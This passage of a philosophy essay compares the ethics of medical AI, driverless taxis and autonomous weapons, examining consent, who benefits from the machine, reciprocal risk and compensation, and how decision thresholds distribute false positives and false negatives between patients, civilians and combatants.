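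Since Cohen wrote, some states have started to require disclosure. Pierce (2025), in *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*, reports that from 1 September 2025 Texas doctors have had to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations. A second Texas statute, *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (Texas Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers AI used in relation to any health care service. The provider must tell the patient by the day the service begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible, and can do so through a link to a web page. Patients cannot sue over a breach, and the statute gives them no right to refuse the software. Providers must therefore give patients information they need for consent, but the statute doesn't require anyone to ask for permission.

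Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should also have the right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but rejects basing it on patients' rational interests, because someone would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. This objection seems sound, since doctors must respect an adult's refusal of an operation even when the reasons are foolish. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2022) add a right to a second opinion, which need not come from a physician.

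A right to refuse AI would be hard to exercise in a modern hospital. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* gives the example of sepsis warnings built into electronic records, which neither patients nor clinicians can typically opt out of. Cohen also imagines a future in which no accessible doctor works without AI, so refusing it means going without care. This would not trouble him if the software produced better results across the board, because patients have no claim to tests that medicine has replaced with better ones.

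Most patients consent to a treatment without separately consenting to a machine's part in choosing it. Their main protection is that they can refuse the treatment. If Nolla's software picks the wrong cream, the patient can decide not to use it.

Doctors treat unconscious patients, who can neither accept nor refuse care, and American law makes an exception to the duty to inform in emergencies. Some machines also treat people without their consent. A fully automatic defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and delivers a shock without anyone pressing a button. An implanted defibrillator also delivers shocks automatically, but its owner agreed to the implant beforehand. Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to use a fully automatic defibrillator without consent, since it may save the person's life and nearly everyone would want it to.

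Patients under compulsory treatment may be awake and refusing it. Many countries let doctors medicate some people detained for severe mental illness, and let officials isolate people with infectious tuberculosis. The usual safeguards are hearings and reviews by a second doctor, which give the patient someone to argue with. Software that decided whom to medicate by force would be far more troubling than Nolla's, even if it were just as accurate and the drug just as mild.

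### Passengers and pedestrians

A Waymo passenger comes close to a clear case of consent. She orders the car, knows that nobody is driving it, and could take a bus instead. But she has little information. In Lin's example, where a car drives off a cliff to spare a school bus, the passenger's general agreement to ride would not obviously cover a program that sacrifices her. The company would have to tell her about it. A small child in the back seat has not agreed to any risk and depends on a parent's decision.

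The pedestrian may know as much about driverless cars as the passenger does, but she has never consented to the risk. Someone might reply that she consents by using the road. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that people can tacitly consent to a government's laws merely by travelling freely on the highway. David Hume answered that a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, when he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

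The American philosopher A. John Simmons later set out when silence counts as consent. People must know that others will take their silence as agreement, and they must have a reasonable chance to object without suffering serious harm. These conditions hold when the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone minds starting early next week. A woman who walks to the shops has not consented to driverless taxis in this way, because nobody asked her about them, they appeared on streets she already used, and she could avoid them only by staying at home.

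Driverless cars may be defensible if road users have accepted traffic in general and the cars are no more dangerous than others, but this defence depends on the size of the risk, not on anyone's agreement. A public authority can't consent for pedestrians either. In 2023 California's regulator let two companies expand their driverless taxi services in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. Such a decision can make a service lawful, and perhaps legitimate, but it isn't the kind of consent a patient gives to an operation.

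It seems worse still to test unfinished software on people who have not agreed to it. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. A safety driver was at the wheel, and US investigators found that the software's design did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. Unlike the patients in Nolla's trial, Herzberg had not agreed to take part in the test.

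American rules for research on human subjects provide a useful standard, although they weren't written for road tests. An ethics board may waive consent only if, among other conditions, the study adds no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of ordinary life, and asking everyone is impracticable. Asking every pedestrian is impracticable, but a company testing a car to find out how safe it is cannot yet show that the risk is minimal. Learner drivers also practise among people who haven't agreed to it, but an instructor sits beside them, and insurers know fairly well how dangerous they are. The charge of experimenting on the public is therefore serious against early, poorly supervised road tests and weak against a service with a long and good safety record.

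### Enlisting and being shot at

Traditional just war theory gives soldiers on both sides the same moral status whatever their cause, if they follow the rules of fighting. Barry and Christie, in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, call this doctrine Equality. According to *Killing in war and the moral equality thesis* (2016), it is the basis for judging the conduct of a war separately from the decision to start it. The doctrine needs a justification, because soldiers who resist an invasion are arguably not liable to be killed.

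Soldiers may be permitted to kill one another because they have consented to the risk. Boxers don't wrong each other by throwing punches, because each agreed to the fight. Thomas Hurka, a Canadian philosopher, argues that people who volunteer for military service similarly accept that enemy soldiers may kill them, and so give up their right not to be killed by them. Walzer thinks the rules of war rest on mutual consent only when soldiers choose to fight one another, as aristocratic warriors sometimes did. Most modern soldiers have little choice, and for them he bases the rules on "shared servitude".

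McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), replies that accepting a risk differs from permitting the harm. A man who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood at night knows that someone may mug him, but he doesn't give muggers permission. A Polish soldier in 1939 likewise knew that German soldiers might kill him, but he hadn't given them permission to do so. The same reasoning defeats the argument that pedestrians tacitly consent, since they also know about a risk and run it without giving up any claim against whoever injures them.

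McMahan adds that permission isn't enough to justify a killing. Even if the Polish soldier had waived his right, the German who shot him would still have been helping an unjust invasion, and would have needed a positive reason to do that. Two men who agree to fight to the death might not be wronging each other, but most of us would still stop them if we could.

Enlistment also lacks several features of ordinary consent. An eighteen-year-old recruit knows little about what he may face, and he may be enlisting because there are few other jobs. His agreement is with his own army, not with the enemy. A patient can stop treatment, but a soldier who leaves is a deserter. The closest he can come to withdrawing consent is to surrender, after which the enemy may no longer attack him. An autonomous weapon that cannot recognise surrender removes this option, though artillery shells can't recognise it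 either.

Conscripts are the hardest case for the consent view. Ukraine and Russia have both conscripted men, some of whom tried hard to avoid service. A conscript who serves under threat of prison has not voluntarily permitted anyone to kill him. Walzer's idea of shared servitude may explain why we should not blame conscripts for fighting, but conscripts who did not choose to fight have not permitted each other to kill. Anyone who relies on consent must either treat attacks on conscripts as wrong or find another justification, which would probably cover volunteers as well.

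### A contract between humans

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020) avoid part of this difficulty by not relying on express consent. They want to explain why many people find killing by robots grotesque, but without condemning ordinary long-range weapons.

Skerker and colleagues start from a duty to support just institutions. People who have this duty give up certain claims against the officials who do the institutions' work, which is why a police officer who follows the rules does not wrong the man he arrests. The duty extends to foreign institutions, so a tourist must obey the local police. In war, a soldier gives up his claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules and represent a basically just state, and they give up the same claim against him. No international body can settle which side is just, so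 a rule that let only the just side shoot would not work. Even a soldier who has never thought about this can be "modeled" as ceding the right, because he took on the role by enlisting and because the arrangement benefits soldiers on both sides. Skerker and colleagues leave out conscripts, whose case they say requires a more complex argument.

They then claim that a person can cede such a right only to a being that can have duties. The enemy soldier receives a permission, and a permission makes sense only for someone whom a prohibition could also bind. Nobody cedes rights to a toaster, a small child or a dog. A machine, they argue, has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die, so it cannot appreciate the value of a human life and therefore cannot have duties. Even a machine that followed the laws of war perfectly would not understand them as moral rules.

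The officer who launches the machine can have duties, so the argument also depends on the claim that he cannot pass his permission on. Similarly, an accountant who is allowed to see a client's financial documents may not send them to another firm, and a business executive can't hand a negotiation over to his seven-year-old daughter. A soldier who fires a rifle passes nothing on because he does the targeting himself, whereas an autonomous weapon does its own targeting. According to Skerker and colleagues, the officer who uses one therefore breaks the contract and wrongs the enemy soldier, even if the weapon makes no mistake and a human could lawfully have shot the same man.

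Artillery makes it hard to say who does the targeting. Suppose a gun crew shells a line of trees where a scout has seen infantry. The crew doesn't know who is there, and who dies is a matter of chance. Presumably the crew still targets those soldiers, because people chose the place, the time and the kind of enemy. But an officer who sends an autonomous weapon to the same trees makes all of these choices too. The difference is that the weapon then selects among the soldiers it finds. It is difficult to see why a soldier would have accepted the risk of being hit by chance but not the risk of being selected by a weapon.

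Skerker and colleagues discuss long-range missiles. An officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he makes the decision and can "intellectually grapple with the weight of his actions". An officer who launches an autonomous weapon can do the same. He doesn't know exactly whom it will kill, but the submarine officer rarely does either.

Mines, which Skerker and colleagues do not discuss, are an even harder case. A buried mine explodes when its sensor detects enough weight, perhaps months after the person who laid it has died. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly, and a mine may not count as one. But if a mine is only the tool of whoever laid it, a simple drone that attacks anything shaped like a tank would seem to be a tool too. If the mine does its own targeting, then every minefield breaks the contract,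 including the marked and fenced minefields around military bases that Sparrow mentions as a defensive use in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016). Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because they go on killing civilians for years. But the treaty allows anti-vehicle mines, and soldiers don't generally think that an enemy who mines a road against tanks has betrayed their trust.

Skerker and colleagues grant that an unsophisticated autonomous weapon is merely the means by which an enemy soldier kills, and they direct their argument at future machines that follow the rules of war at least as well as people do. The Russian drones that are said to look for propane tanks are presumably unsophisticated, so, oddly, using one against soldiers would not break the contract, while using a much better weapon that reliably spared men who surrendered would.

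The ban on passing permission to a machine is also doubtful outside war. The owner of an implanted defibrillator has allowed her doctors to use a machine that decides when to give her a shock. She has not ceded any rights to the device and doesn't need to, because her permission to the doctors covers its use. If a soldier can be modelled as permitting the enemy to attack him, it is unclear why this permission could not also cover the use of a machine. Skerker and colleagues would have to say that killing is special in a way that the general idea of ceding a right doesn't capture. Two of those colleagues, Purves and Jenkins, had argued in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons was illusory. For the weapons that armies have now, that earlier view looks more plausible.

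### Civilians and pedestrians

Civilians in war are the clearest case of people who have not consented to the risk. The student who died at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had not enlisted or taken any role that might imply consent. Skerker and colleagues nevertheless extend their model to civilians. They argue that everyone wants an army to protect them, and that armies can rarely fight without killing some foreign civilians. They conclude that all civilians can be modelled as accepting the rule of proportionality, and that an attacker who scrupulously follows it does not wrong the civilians he kills as a side effect.

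If that reasoning is sound, it works at least as well for roads. Pedestrians want ambulances and deliveries, so other people must drive near them, and they can be modelled as accepting a reasonable amount of danger from traffic. In both cases the consent is hypothetical, like that of the neighbour with the ladder, and shows at most that the rules are fair. In terms of consent, the pedestrian is therefore much more like the civilian than like the patient who can refuse a cream.

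Skerker and colleagues add that civilians cede this right only to beings who understand the value of human life and will therefore endanger them only reluctantly. Applied to traffic, this condition would mean that pedestrians have accepted danger from human drivers but not from a taxi's software, which, like a missile, feels no reluctance. Anyone who opposes autonomous weapons for this reason should explain why it doesn't also count against driverless taxis.

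Weapons and civilian machines therefore both put people at risk without their consent, so a lack of consent doesn't distinguish them. Adults who choose a treatment or a taxi ride have consented, while pedestrians, civilians, conscripts and unconscious or unwilling patients have not, and volunteer soldiers fall somewhere in between. An unconscious man may still be glad of the defibrillator when he wakes up, and a pedestrian may live in a city with fewer crashes, but a drone attack can hardly benefit the soldier it targets.

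## Whether the affected person gains from the machine

A person can benefit from a machine without having agreed to its use, as when a defibrillator revives an unconscious man. Consent doesn't guarantee a benefit either. A healthy volunteer who takes a new drug so that researchers can find a safe dose has consented, but usually gains only a fee.

People can also be harmed by something that was a good bet. A seat belt may trap a driver in a burning car, but he was right to wear it because it made his death less likely. Likewise, a policy is in someone's interest in advance if it improves their prospects before anyone knows whom it will harm.

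When people cannot give or refuse consent, a large enough benefit of this sort can take its place. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) imagine an unconscious man, Ali, who has a two-thirds chance of dying from cancer. If an operation would cut his risk of death to one third, they think it is clearly permissible for surgeons to operate. They are less sure if the operation is only slightly safer than the cancer, because surgeons who operate risk killing him, whereas if they do not operate, they risk only letting him die.

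### The duty to act for the patient

Doctors have a duty to choose a treatment because it is good for the patient, and to put her interests ahead of their own and, mostly, ahead of other people's. A doctor who prescribes a drug because its manufacturer pays him breaches this duty even if the drug works. The duty has limits. A doctor may report an infectious disease against the patient's wishes, and a hospital with one free bed has to choose who gets it, but no doctor may injure one patient to help another.

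In 2019 Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford technology ethicist, used this duty to explain why the principles of medical ethics would not work as well for AI. Doctors and patients share the aim of improving the patient's health, whereas AI developers usually work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their products affect. Medical software is meant to serve the patient's health, but it usually comes from such a company. If Nolla earned a commission on one of its eight acne creams, its software could favour that cream in close cases, and hardly any patients would notice.

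Software that helps a health insurer decide whether to pay for care may use the same records as diagnostic software, but its purpose is not to help the patient. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, alleging that it had used an algorithm to cut short elderly people's nursing care. The company says the tool does not make coverage decisions. An insurer can fairly argue that rules against paying for useless treatments keep premiums low, so every customer gains in advance from some refusals. But the insurer also saves money when its software wrongly refuses a claim, whereas normally nobody gains when diagnostic software misses a tumour.

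Screening departs less from the duty, because it looks for disease in people who feel well. Suppose software reads the scans of 2,000 people. This prevents one death, but ten people undergo treatment they never needed. Each participant's chance of dying falls by one in 2,000, in exchange for a one in 200 chance of pointless treatment. If the treatment is mild, screening is in each participant's interest before the results are known, and the doctors can still say they are acting for her. They could not say so if the software made most of its mistakes on one group of patients while another group got most of the benefit.

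Screening also competes with care for the sick. With the same money, a health service might save ten lives by screening 100,000 people at low risk or five by treating 100 people at high risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, traces the conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk to the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. A doctor who thinks only of the patient in front of her will favour treating the 100 people at high risk.

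### Pedestrians and reciprocal risk

A taxi company has no duty to look after a pedestrian's health, but she may still gain from its driverless cars. Suppose that human drivers kill ten pedestrians a year in a city of a million, and that driverless cars would kill four. If everyone walks about equally, each person's yearly risk falls from ten in a million to four in a million. The cars may kill someone whom human drivers would not have killed. But nobody could have known this beforehand, and the change was in the victim's interest when it was made because it lowered her risk.

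Road users also endanger one another, which seems to make the danger fairer. Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) built a theory of compensation on this idea. Risks are reciprocal when people expose each other to roughly the same degree of danger, as two aircraft do when they fly close together. An aircraft also endangers the houses below it, but they don't endanger the aircraft, so that risk is nonreciprocal. Fletcher held that people must put up with reciprocal risks but that the victim of a nonreciprocal one has a right to compensation. So dog owners owe each other nothing for the ordinary risks of dogs, while someone who brings an unruly horse into the city should pay for the harm it does. The theory rests on a principle of equal security, which gives everyone a right to as much safety as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else.

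Driverless taxis fit this picture badly. In ordinary traffic, a pedestrian poses little danger to a driver, but the two may swap roles tomorrow. An empty taxi never swaps places with a pedestrian, and has nobody inside for a pedestrian to injure. On Fletcher's theory, the taxi company is therefore rather like the airline, and should pay for injuries even when it has taken every reasonable precaution. It need not stop running taxis, because Fletcher accepts that society may often need to distribute risk unequally.

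Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity as such. He thinks two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the risky activity. These also count against the taxi company, which controls the software and collects the fares. But they give some weight to the pedestrian's gain in safety, which Fletcher's comparison of risks leaves out.

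### People newly at risk

Average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose the taxis wait between rides on a street that used to be quiet, and a woman who lives there and never takes one now faces a yearly risk of three in a million instead of two. Telling her that the city as a whole is safer is no answer. *So severe and close restraint*, an essay on pandemic lockdowns, explains why many philosophers would take her side. On their view, a greater benefit later can make up for a burden on the same person now, as when a child has a painful vaccination, but a benefit to somebody else cannot. The essay describes the lockdowns of 2020 as a massive shift of risk from the old to the young, who were in little danger from the virus. It still concludes that adding up costs and benefits is worth keeping, because the alternatives may ignore substantial harms to many people in order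 to prevent slightly bigger harms to a few.

The alternative it refers to is contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Contractualists compare people's objections one by one instead of adding them up. The philosopher Johann Frick applies this to social risk by measuring each person's objection in advance, according to how a policy affects their prospects. The woman on the quiet street can then object to an extra risk of one in a million. Someone on a busy road, whose risk the taxis would cut from twelve in a million to four, can object more strongly to a ban. So the taxis may run, although the woman's risk rises and she gets nothing in return.

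That is hard on whoever the taxi hits. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses an Amish farmer called Jeb, who never flies but loses an arm to debris falling from an airliner. Ten million people live under flight paths as he does, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury, so about ten injuries are foreseeable. Some contractualists measure Jeb's objection to air travel in advance, which makes it tiny. Others measure it afterwards, by what the expected victims will suffer, and would forbid the flights unless the victims receive enough compensation.

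Endörfer argues against judging a risk by people's prospects before anyone is harmed. If an airline promises $500,000 to each person injured, and everyone under the flight paths has a one-in-a-million chance of injury, the promise is worth 50 cents to each of them ($500,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $0.50). The airline could instead give everyone 50 cents beforehand and pay nothing to Jeb, an accident victim. Everyone's prospects would be just as good, and either scheme would cost about $5 million. Endörfer calls the 50-cent scheme callous, and a defender of Frick's approach would need a further principle to rule it out. A taxi company that puts new people at risk should therefore do what it cheaply can to reduce that risk, such as by parking idle cars off the street, and should properly compensate those it injures.

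### Programming before anyone knows who will die

Francis and Karhu think that the interests people have in advance can justify programming a machine to do something that would be wrong for a person to do in that situation. They reject what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, the view that we may program a machine to do something if and only if an impartial person in the same situation would be allowed to do it.

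Their main example is a medical robot attached to three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, whose blood types are A, B and AB. All three have a disease that will soon reach stage A, B or AB. The stages are equally likely, and all three patients will reach the same one. Each stage kills the two patients whose blood type doesn't match it. The robot can give a drug either to all three or to none. The drug kills the patient who would have lived and cures the other two.

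Suppose a doctor with three patients knows the disease has reached stage A. If she gives the drug, she kills Ali, who would have been fine, to save the other two. Most people think she may not give it. Now suppose the engineers must decide today, irrevocably, whether the robot will give the drug once the disease reaches its next stage. Each patient's chance of dying is two thirds without the drug and one third with it. Francis and Karhu think the engineers may program the robot to give it, although the robot will then do what the doctor may not.

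One objection is that the engineers know one healthy patient will die, so it shouldn't matter that they don't know which one. Francis and Karhu answer by splitting the drug into three, one for each patient. Ali's drug cuts his risk from two thirds to one third and does nothing to the others, so giving it to him is like operating on his cancer. The same is true of Bianca's and Annabelle's. Giving all three drugs has exactly the same effect as giving the original one. Francis and Karhu also point out that lorries delivering aspirin for headaches are bound to kill a few people, yet hardly anyone thinks the deliveries should stop.

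Frick objects that people cannot escape a moral demand by having a machine act for them later. In his example, a hundred children are paralysed from the waist down, and a doctor can start a machine that picks ten at random, kills them in experiments and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Francis and Karhu agree that this may well be wrong, but they blame the use of the children's bodies, not the lapse of time. It would seem just as bad to kill ten children at random by pressing a button and then experiment on their bodies, even if all the children had agreed to have their bodies used this way after death.

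Francis and Karhu claim only that an act has some justification if it is in everyone's interest in advance. They mention other philosophers' examples in which this seems far too little to justify the act, such as ambulances with automatic brakes that do not stop for a pedestrian when there are more lives to save on board.

### Whether the argument covers weapons

The argument fits one kind of autonomous weapon, missile defence, quite well. Suppose a missile heading for a city of a million would kill fifty people, and shooting it down would drop debris that kills one. The defence system cuts each resident's risk of death from fifty in a million to one in a million. Nobody knows beforehand whom the debris will hit, and anyone it does hit was as likely as the others to be saved. A person who could see where the debris would land might hesitate to fire, but the engineers have a good reason to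 program the system to fire.

The programmers of an autonomous weapon may not know which soldiers it will kill, but they know that the dead will be on the other side and the benefits will go to their own. In the hospital example, ignorance matters because each patient might be the one the robot saves. An enemy soldier has no such chance, so not knowing which soldier will die does nothing to justify the killing to any of them.

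The argument looks more promising for civilians who live near the fighting. Suppose soldiers attacking a village of a thousand people would be expected to kill six civilians, and an autonomous weapon two. Each villager's risk of being killed falls from 0.6 to 0.2 per cent. But the army is the source of this danger, whereas Ali had cancer before the surgeons arrived, and the villagers would be safer still if the army did not attack. The comparison with soldiers is fair only if the army would be entitled to attack anyway. It also assumes that the army attacks as often as before. If the army attacks four times instead of once because the weapon puts none of its own soldiers at risk, each villager's risk rises to about 0.8 per cent.

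Whether a driverless taxi makes a pedestrian safer also depends on what it is compared with. If it replaces a human driver's trip, it may make her safer, but if it makes an extra trip or circles the block empty, it only adds to her risk, however well it drives.

Francis and Karhu also admit that it would be odd to program the robot to give the drug and then, on learning that Ali would be the one to die, rush in to stop it. One of their solutions is to limit the argument to machines that nobody can interfere with later. This may be harmless in a hospital, but for weapons it would mean that the argument applies best when no officer can call off an attack, which is what many critics fear most. Another solution is to say that people who have programmed a machine fairly may let it run, just as people who hold a fair lottery may abide by the result, but an army that attacks a village is not itself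 an entrant in the lottery.

Francis and Karhu's second argument relies on deterrence rather than hidden identities. A police force might publicly program robots to respond to any kidnapping with lethal force, even if the hostages would die too. If kidnappers knew this, there might be no kidnappings, and then the robots would never kill anyone. An army might defend automatic retaliation in the same way. However, such a threat is harmless only while it works. Francis and Karhu's version for nuclear war assumes that enemies are rational and accidents are impossible, but in real wars weapons go astray, as the drone did at Zaporizhzhia.

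### Targets and civilians

A patient normally wants diagnostic software to be accurate even if it finds a tumour, since the doctors can then try to remove it. A targeted soldier is better off if the weapon's software fails to recognise him, because he will probably die if it succeeds. He may benefit if the weapon kills quickly instead of burning him, or holds its fire when he surrenders. These benefits are good reasons to build such features into any weapon that armies are going to use, but they don't give him a reason to want the attack.

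Civilians want targeting software to be accurate. A woman who lives beside a munitions factory would rather a bomb hit the factory than her home, much as a patient would rather the surgeon remove the correct kidney. But the patient also wants the operation, while the woman may not want the raid at all.

Whether a civilian gains from a weapon depends on who is using it and what for. People in a city under attack by drones gain from weapons that shoot the drones down, and people under occupation may hope that their own side's weapons work, even at some risk to themselves. But a raid may benefit civilians on the attacker's side while leaving people near the target with only the danger, which puts them in Jeb's position or worse. The laws of war do not generally entitle them to compensation for a lawful attack, although some armies make small voluntary payments. Without such a payment, they do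 not get even the limited answer that a taxi company can offer a woman on a quiet street.

### Rules that benefit both sides

Benbaji and Statman argue in *War by Agreement* that the rules of war rest on a fair agreement from which both sides can expect to benefit. States would find it harder to deter and survive attacks if soldiers refused to fight until they were convinced that the war was just, so states treat soldiers on both sides as moral equals. They also forbid attacks on enemy civilians, even those who contribute a good deal to an unjust war, because a general ban reduces the killing. Under this agreement, soldiers lose some of their ordinary moral rights but gain the protection of an army.

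According to *War by Agreement*, an agreement changes people's rights only if its rules leave the parties better off than if each relied on its own efforts to protect its rights, the rules do not create unfair relationships, and people actually accept them, not just hypothetically. The argument from agreement therefore needs more than good prospects, unlike the argument about the medical robot.

Autonomous weapons do not obviously meet the condition of mutual benefit. Suppose that each of two rival states rates its situation at 3 if neither has such weapons, 2 if both do, 4 if only it has them and 1 if only its rival does. Each state does better by building them whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival has none and 2 instead of 1 if its rival has them. But if both build them, both get 2 when they could have had 3. On these numbers the states share an interest in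 banning the weapons. If the weapons spared so many civilians that both states rated a world where both have them at 3.5, they would share an interest in allowing them. We can't work out which numbers are right just by favoring rules that benefit both sides.

It is also uncertain whether the condition of fairness is met. A permission that only rich armies could afford to use would favour them from the start, but cheap drones may help weaker states more.

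States have not accepted any rule specific to these weapons. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference decides by consensus, so one country can block a stronger text, and activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

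There is little evidence in this record of the free acceptance that Benbaji and Statman require, either of a permission or of a ban. A defender of the weapons could say that states have already accepted the ordinary rules of war, which permit any weapon that can distinguish soldiers from civilians. This is a reasonable point about the law, but states adopted those rules when people chose the targets, and 163 states evidently still consider the matter open.

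A reviewer of Benbaji and Statman's *War by Agreement* doubts that citizens of authoritarian states have validly accepted even the existing rules. People may go along with a government out of fear or habit, and the reviewer thinks this does not entitle the government to give up their right to life. Benbaji and Statman might answer that a ruler's signature counts if decent citizens would have agreed to the treaty themselves. The reviewer replies that the ruler's decision then makes no difference, so it is unclear in what sense there is still an agreement. If the reviewer is right, a conscript from such a state has not accepted the use of autonomous weapons against him merely because his government voted for it in Geneva.

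The Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, comes closer to what both sides could want. Soldiers in either army would have less to fear, and both sides could keep the systems that shoot down missiles aimed at their cities. A state that expected to win with weapons that hunt soldiers would still have a reason to refuse, even if its own conscripts would gain from the ban.

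## Who bears the cost of false alarms and missed targets

Medical and targeting software can be wrong in two ways, and the people who set it up usually have to accept more of one kind of mistake to get less of the other. A false positive leads someone to act when they shouldn't, such as by treating a healthy patient or attacking a farmer carrying a shovel. A false negative leads them not to act when they should, such as by missing a tumour or a soldier carrying a rifle.

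Most classifiers give each case a score. For example, software might rate shadows on lung scans from 0 to 100. A hospital that follows up every shadow above 40 will find nearly all the tumours but alarm many healthy people. If it follows up only those above 70, it will alarm few people but miss more tumours. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) argued that the right cutoff for such a test depends on what the doctor cares about, which might be health or expense. Better software makes fewer errors, but somebody still has to choose the cutoff.

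### When to act on a probability

The usual way of choosing a threshold comes from medicine, where the doctors Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. Evidence comes in degrees, but a doctor either treats or doesn't, and *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between the evidence and the decision.

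Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p. Let B be the benefit of acting rightly, which is how much better a sick patient does with treatment than without it. Let H be the harm of acting wrongly, which is how much worse a healthy person does with treatment than without it. Treating gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H.

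Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B).

The decision threshold is the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one, so only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/10, and the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above that, including people who are probably healthy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria as an example of a disease that clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. Clinicians want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

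This formula applies when the doctor can't learn anything more. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer considered a further test with risks of its own and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, between the two he should test, and above the upper one he should treat without testing.

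In ordinary treatment, the patient bears the harm of both kinds of mistake. If he takes a drug he doesn't need, he suffers the side effects, and if he goes without a drug he needs, he suffers the disease. So he can decide how much each matters. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the harm of the treatment by a number that expresses how bad the patient thinks it is compared with the disease. Suppose a disease disables 30 per cent of the people who have it and go untreated. A drug prevents 80 per cent of these disabilities but causes serious bleeding in 3 per cent of everyone who takes it. A patient who thinks the bleeding is as bad as the disability should take the drug if his probability of having the disease is above 0.03/(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.125. For a patient who thinks the bleeding is twice as bad, the threshold is 0.25. If the software gives both of them a probability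 of 0.2, only the first should take the drug.

People often find it hard to put such preferences into numbers. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of a woman who is considering having both breasts removed as a precaution because she has a BRCA1 mutation, which makes breast cancer much more likely. Her doctor can ask how much she would mind the surgery, which no formula can determine.

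### When the mistakes fall on different people

If a weapon fires when a score is high enough, someone has to set the threshold. That choice is a moral judgement about how much harm to one person counts against harm to another, whether or not the person making it sees it that way. A false positive kills a civilian, while a false negative leaves a combatant free to attack soldiers or other civilians. The two mistakes kill different people, so none of them can make that judgement on their own behalf.

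Suppose that wrongly killing a civilian is ten times as bad as missing a combatant. The probability threshold for firing is then 10/11, or about 0.91. It would be 0.5 if the two mistakes were equally bad, and 0.99 if killing the civilian were a hundred times as bad. The ratio of ten could be defended on the grounds that a combatant who gets away may never hurt anyone, whereas the civilian is certainly dead. A sergeant whose platoon is under fire and a villager looking up at a drone would still be unlikely to choose the same ratio.

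One can also reason in reverse, as Lazar (2017) does in *Risky Killing*, and infer how much someone values a life from the risks she takes with it. He imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who hears what may be a voice inside a building and blows it up anyway, though she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that someone is in there. Since her profit is certain, she must value not killing an innocent person at no more than 1.25 times the profit. If the chance had been 0.01, one could infer only that she valued it at no more than a hundred times the profit. Similarly, an army that lets its weapons fire when there is a 0.8 probability that the target is a combatant treats a civilian's death as at most four times as bad as missing a combatant.

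The threshold applies to the probability that a particular person is a combatant, which depends on how common combatants are in the population as well as on the software's accuracy. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people in a town are combatants, and that the system catches 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. It flags 18 combatants and 49 civilians, so only 27 per cent of the people it flags are combatants. A weapon that attacked them all would kill nearly three civilians for every combatant. To meet the 0.91 threshold while still catching 18 combatants, the system could flag only one civilian, which is a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent.

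The same system might be good enough at the front. If 400 people out of 1,000 are combatants, it flags 360 of them and 30 civilians, so 92 per cent of the people it flags are combatants. An army therefore can't approve a weapon on its test results without also saying where it will use the weapon. Even then, the enemy may be able to change the error rates, for instance with decoys.

Now suppose the 1,000 people are women attending cancer screening, and 20 of them have cancer. The software flags the same 67, and the hospital recalls them for another test. The 49 healthy women among them may have a miserable week, but few will be treated. If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm the cancer in about 16 of the 18 women who have it and wrongly find it in two or three of the 49. About 87 per cent of the women who test positive twice will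 have cancer, compared with 27 per cent of those flagged the first time. A recall does little harm, so the hospital can use a low threshold for recalling women and a much higher one for operating on them.

An army can also check a suspected target twice, by sending another drone or asking a person to look. But a patient comes back for a second test because she wants to know the answer, while a suspected combatant may drive away before the check is finished. The second check also has to be able to catch the first one's mistakes, and a shovel that looks like a rifle to one camera will often look like a rifle to the next.

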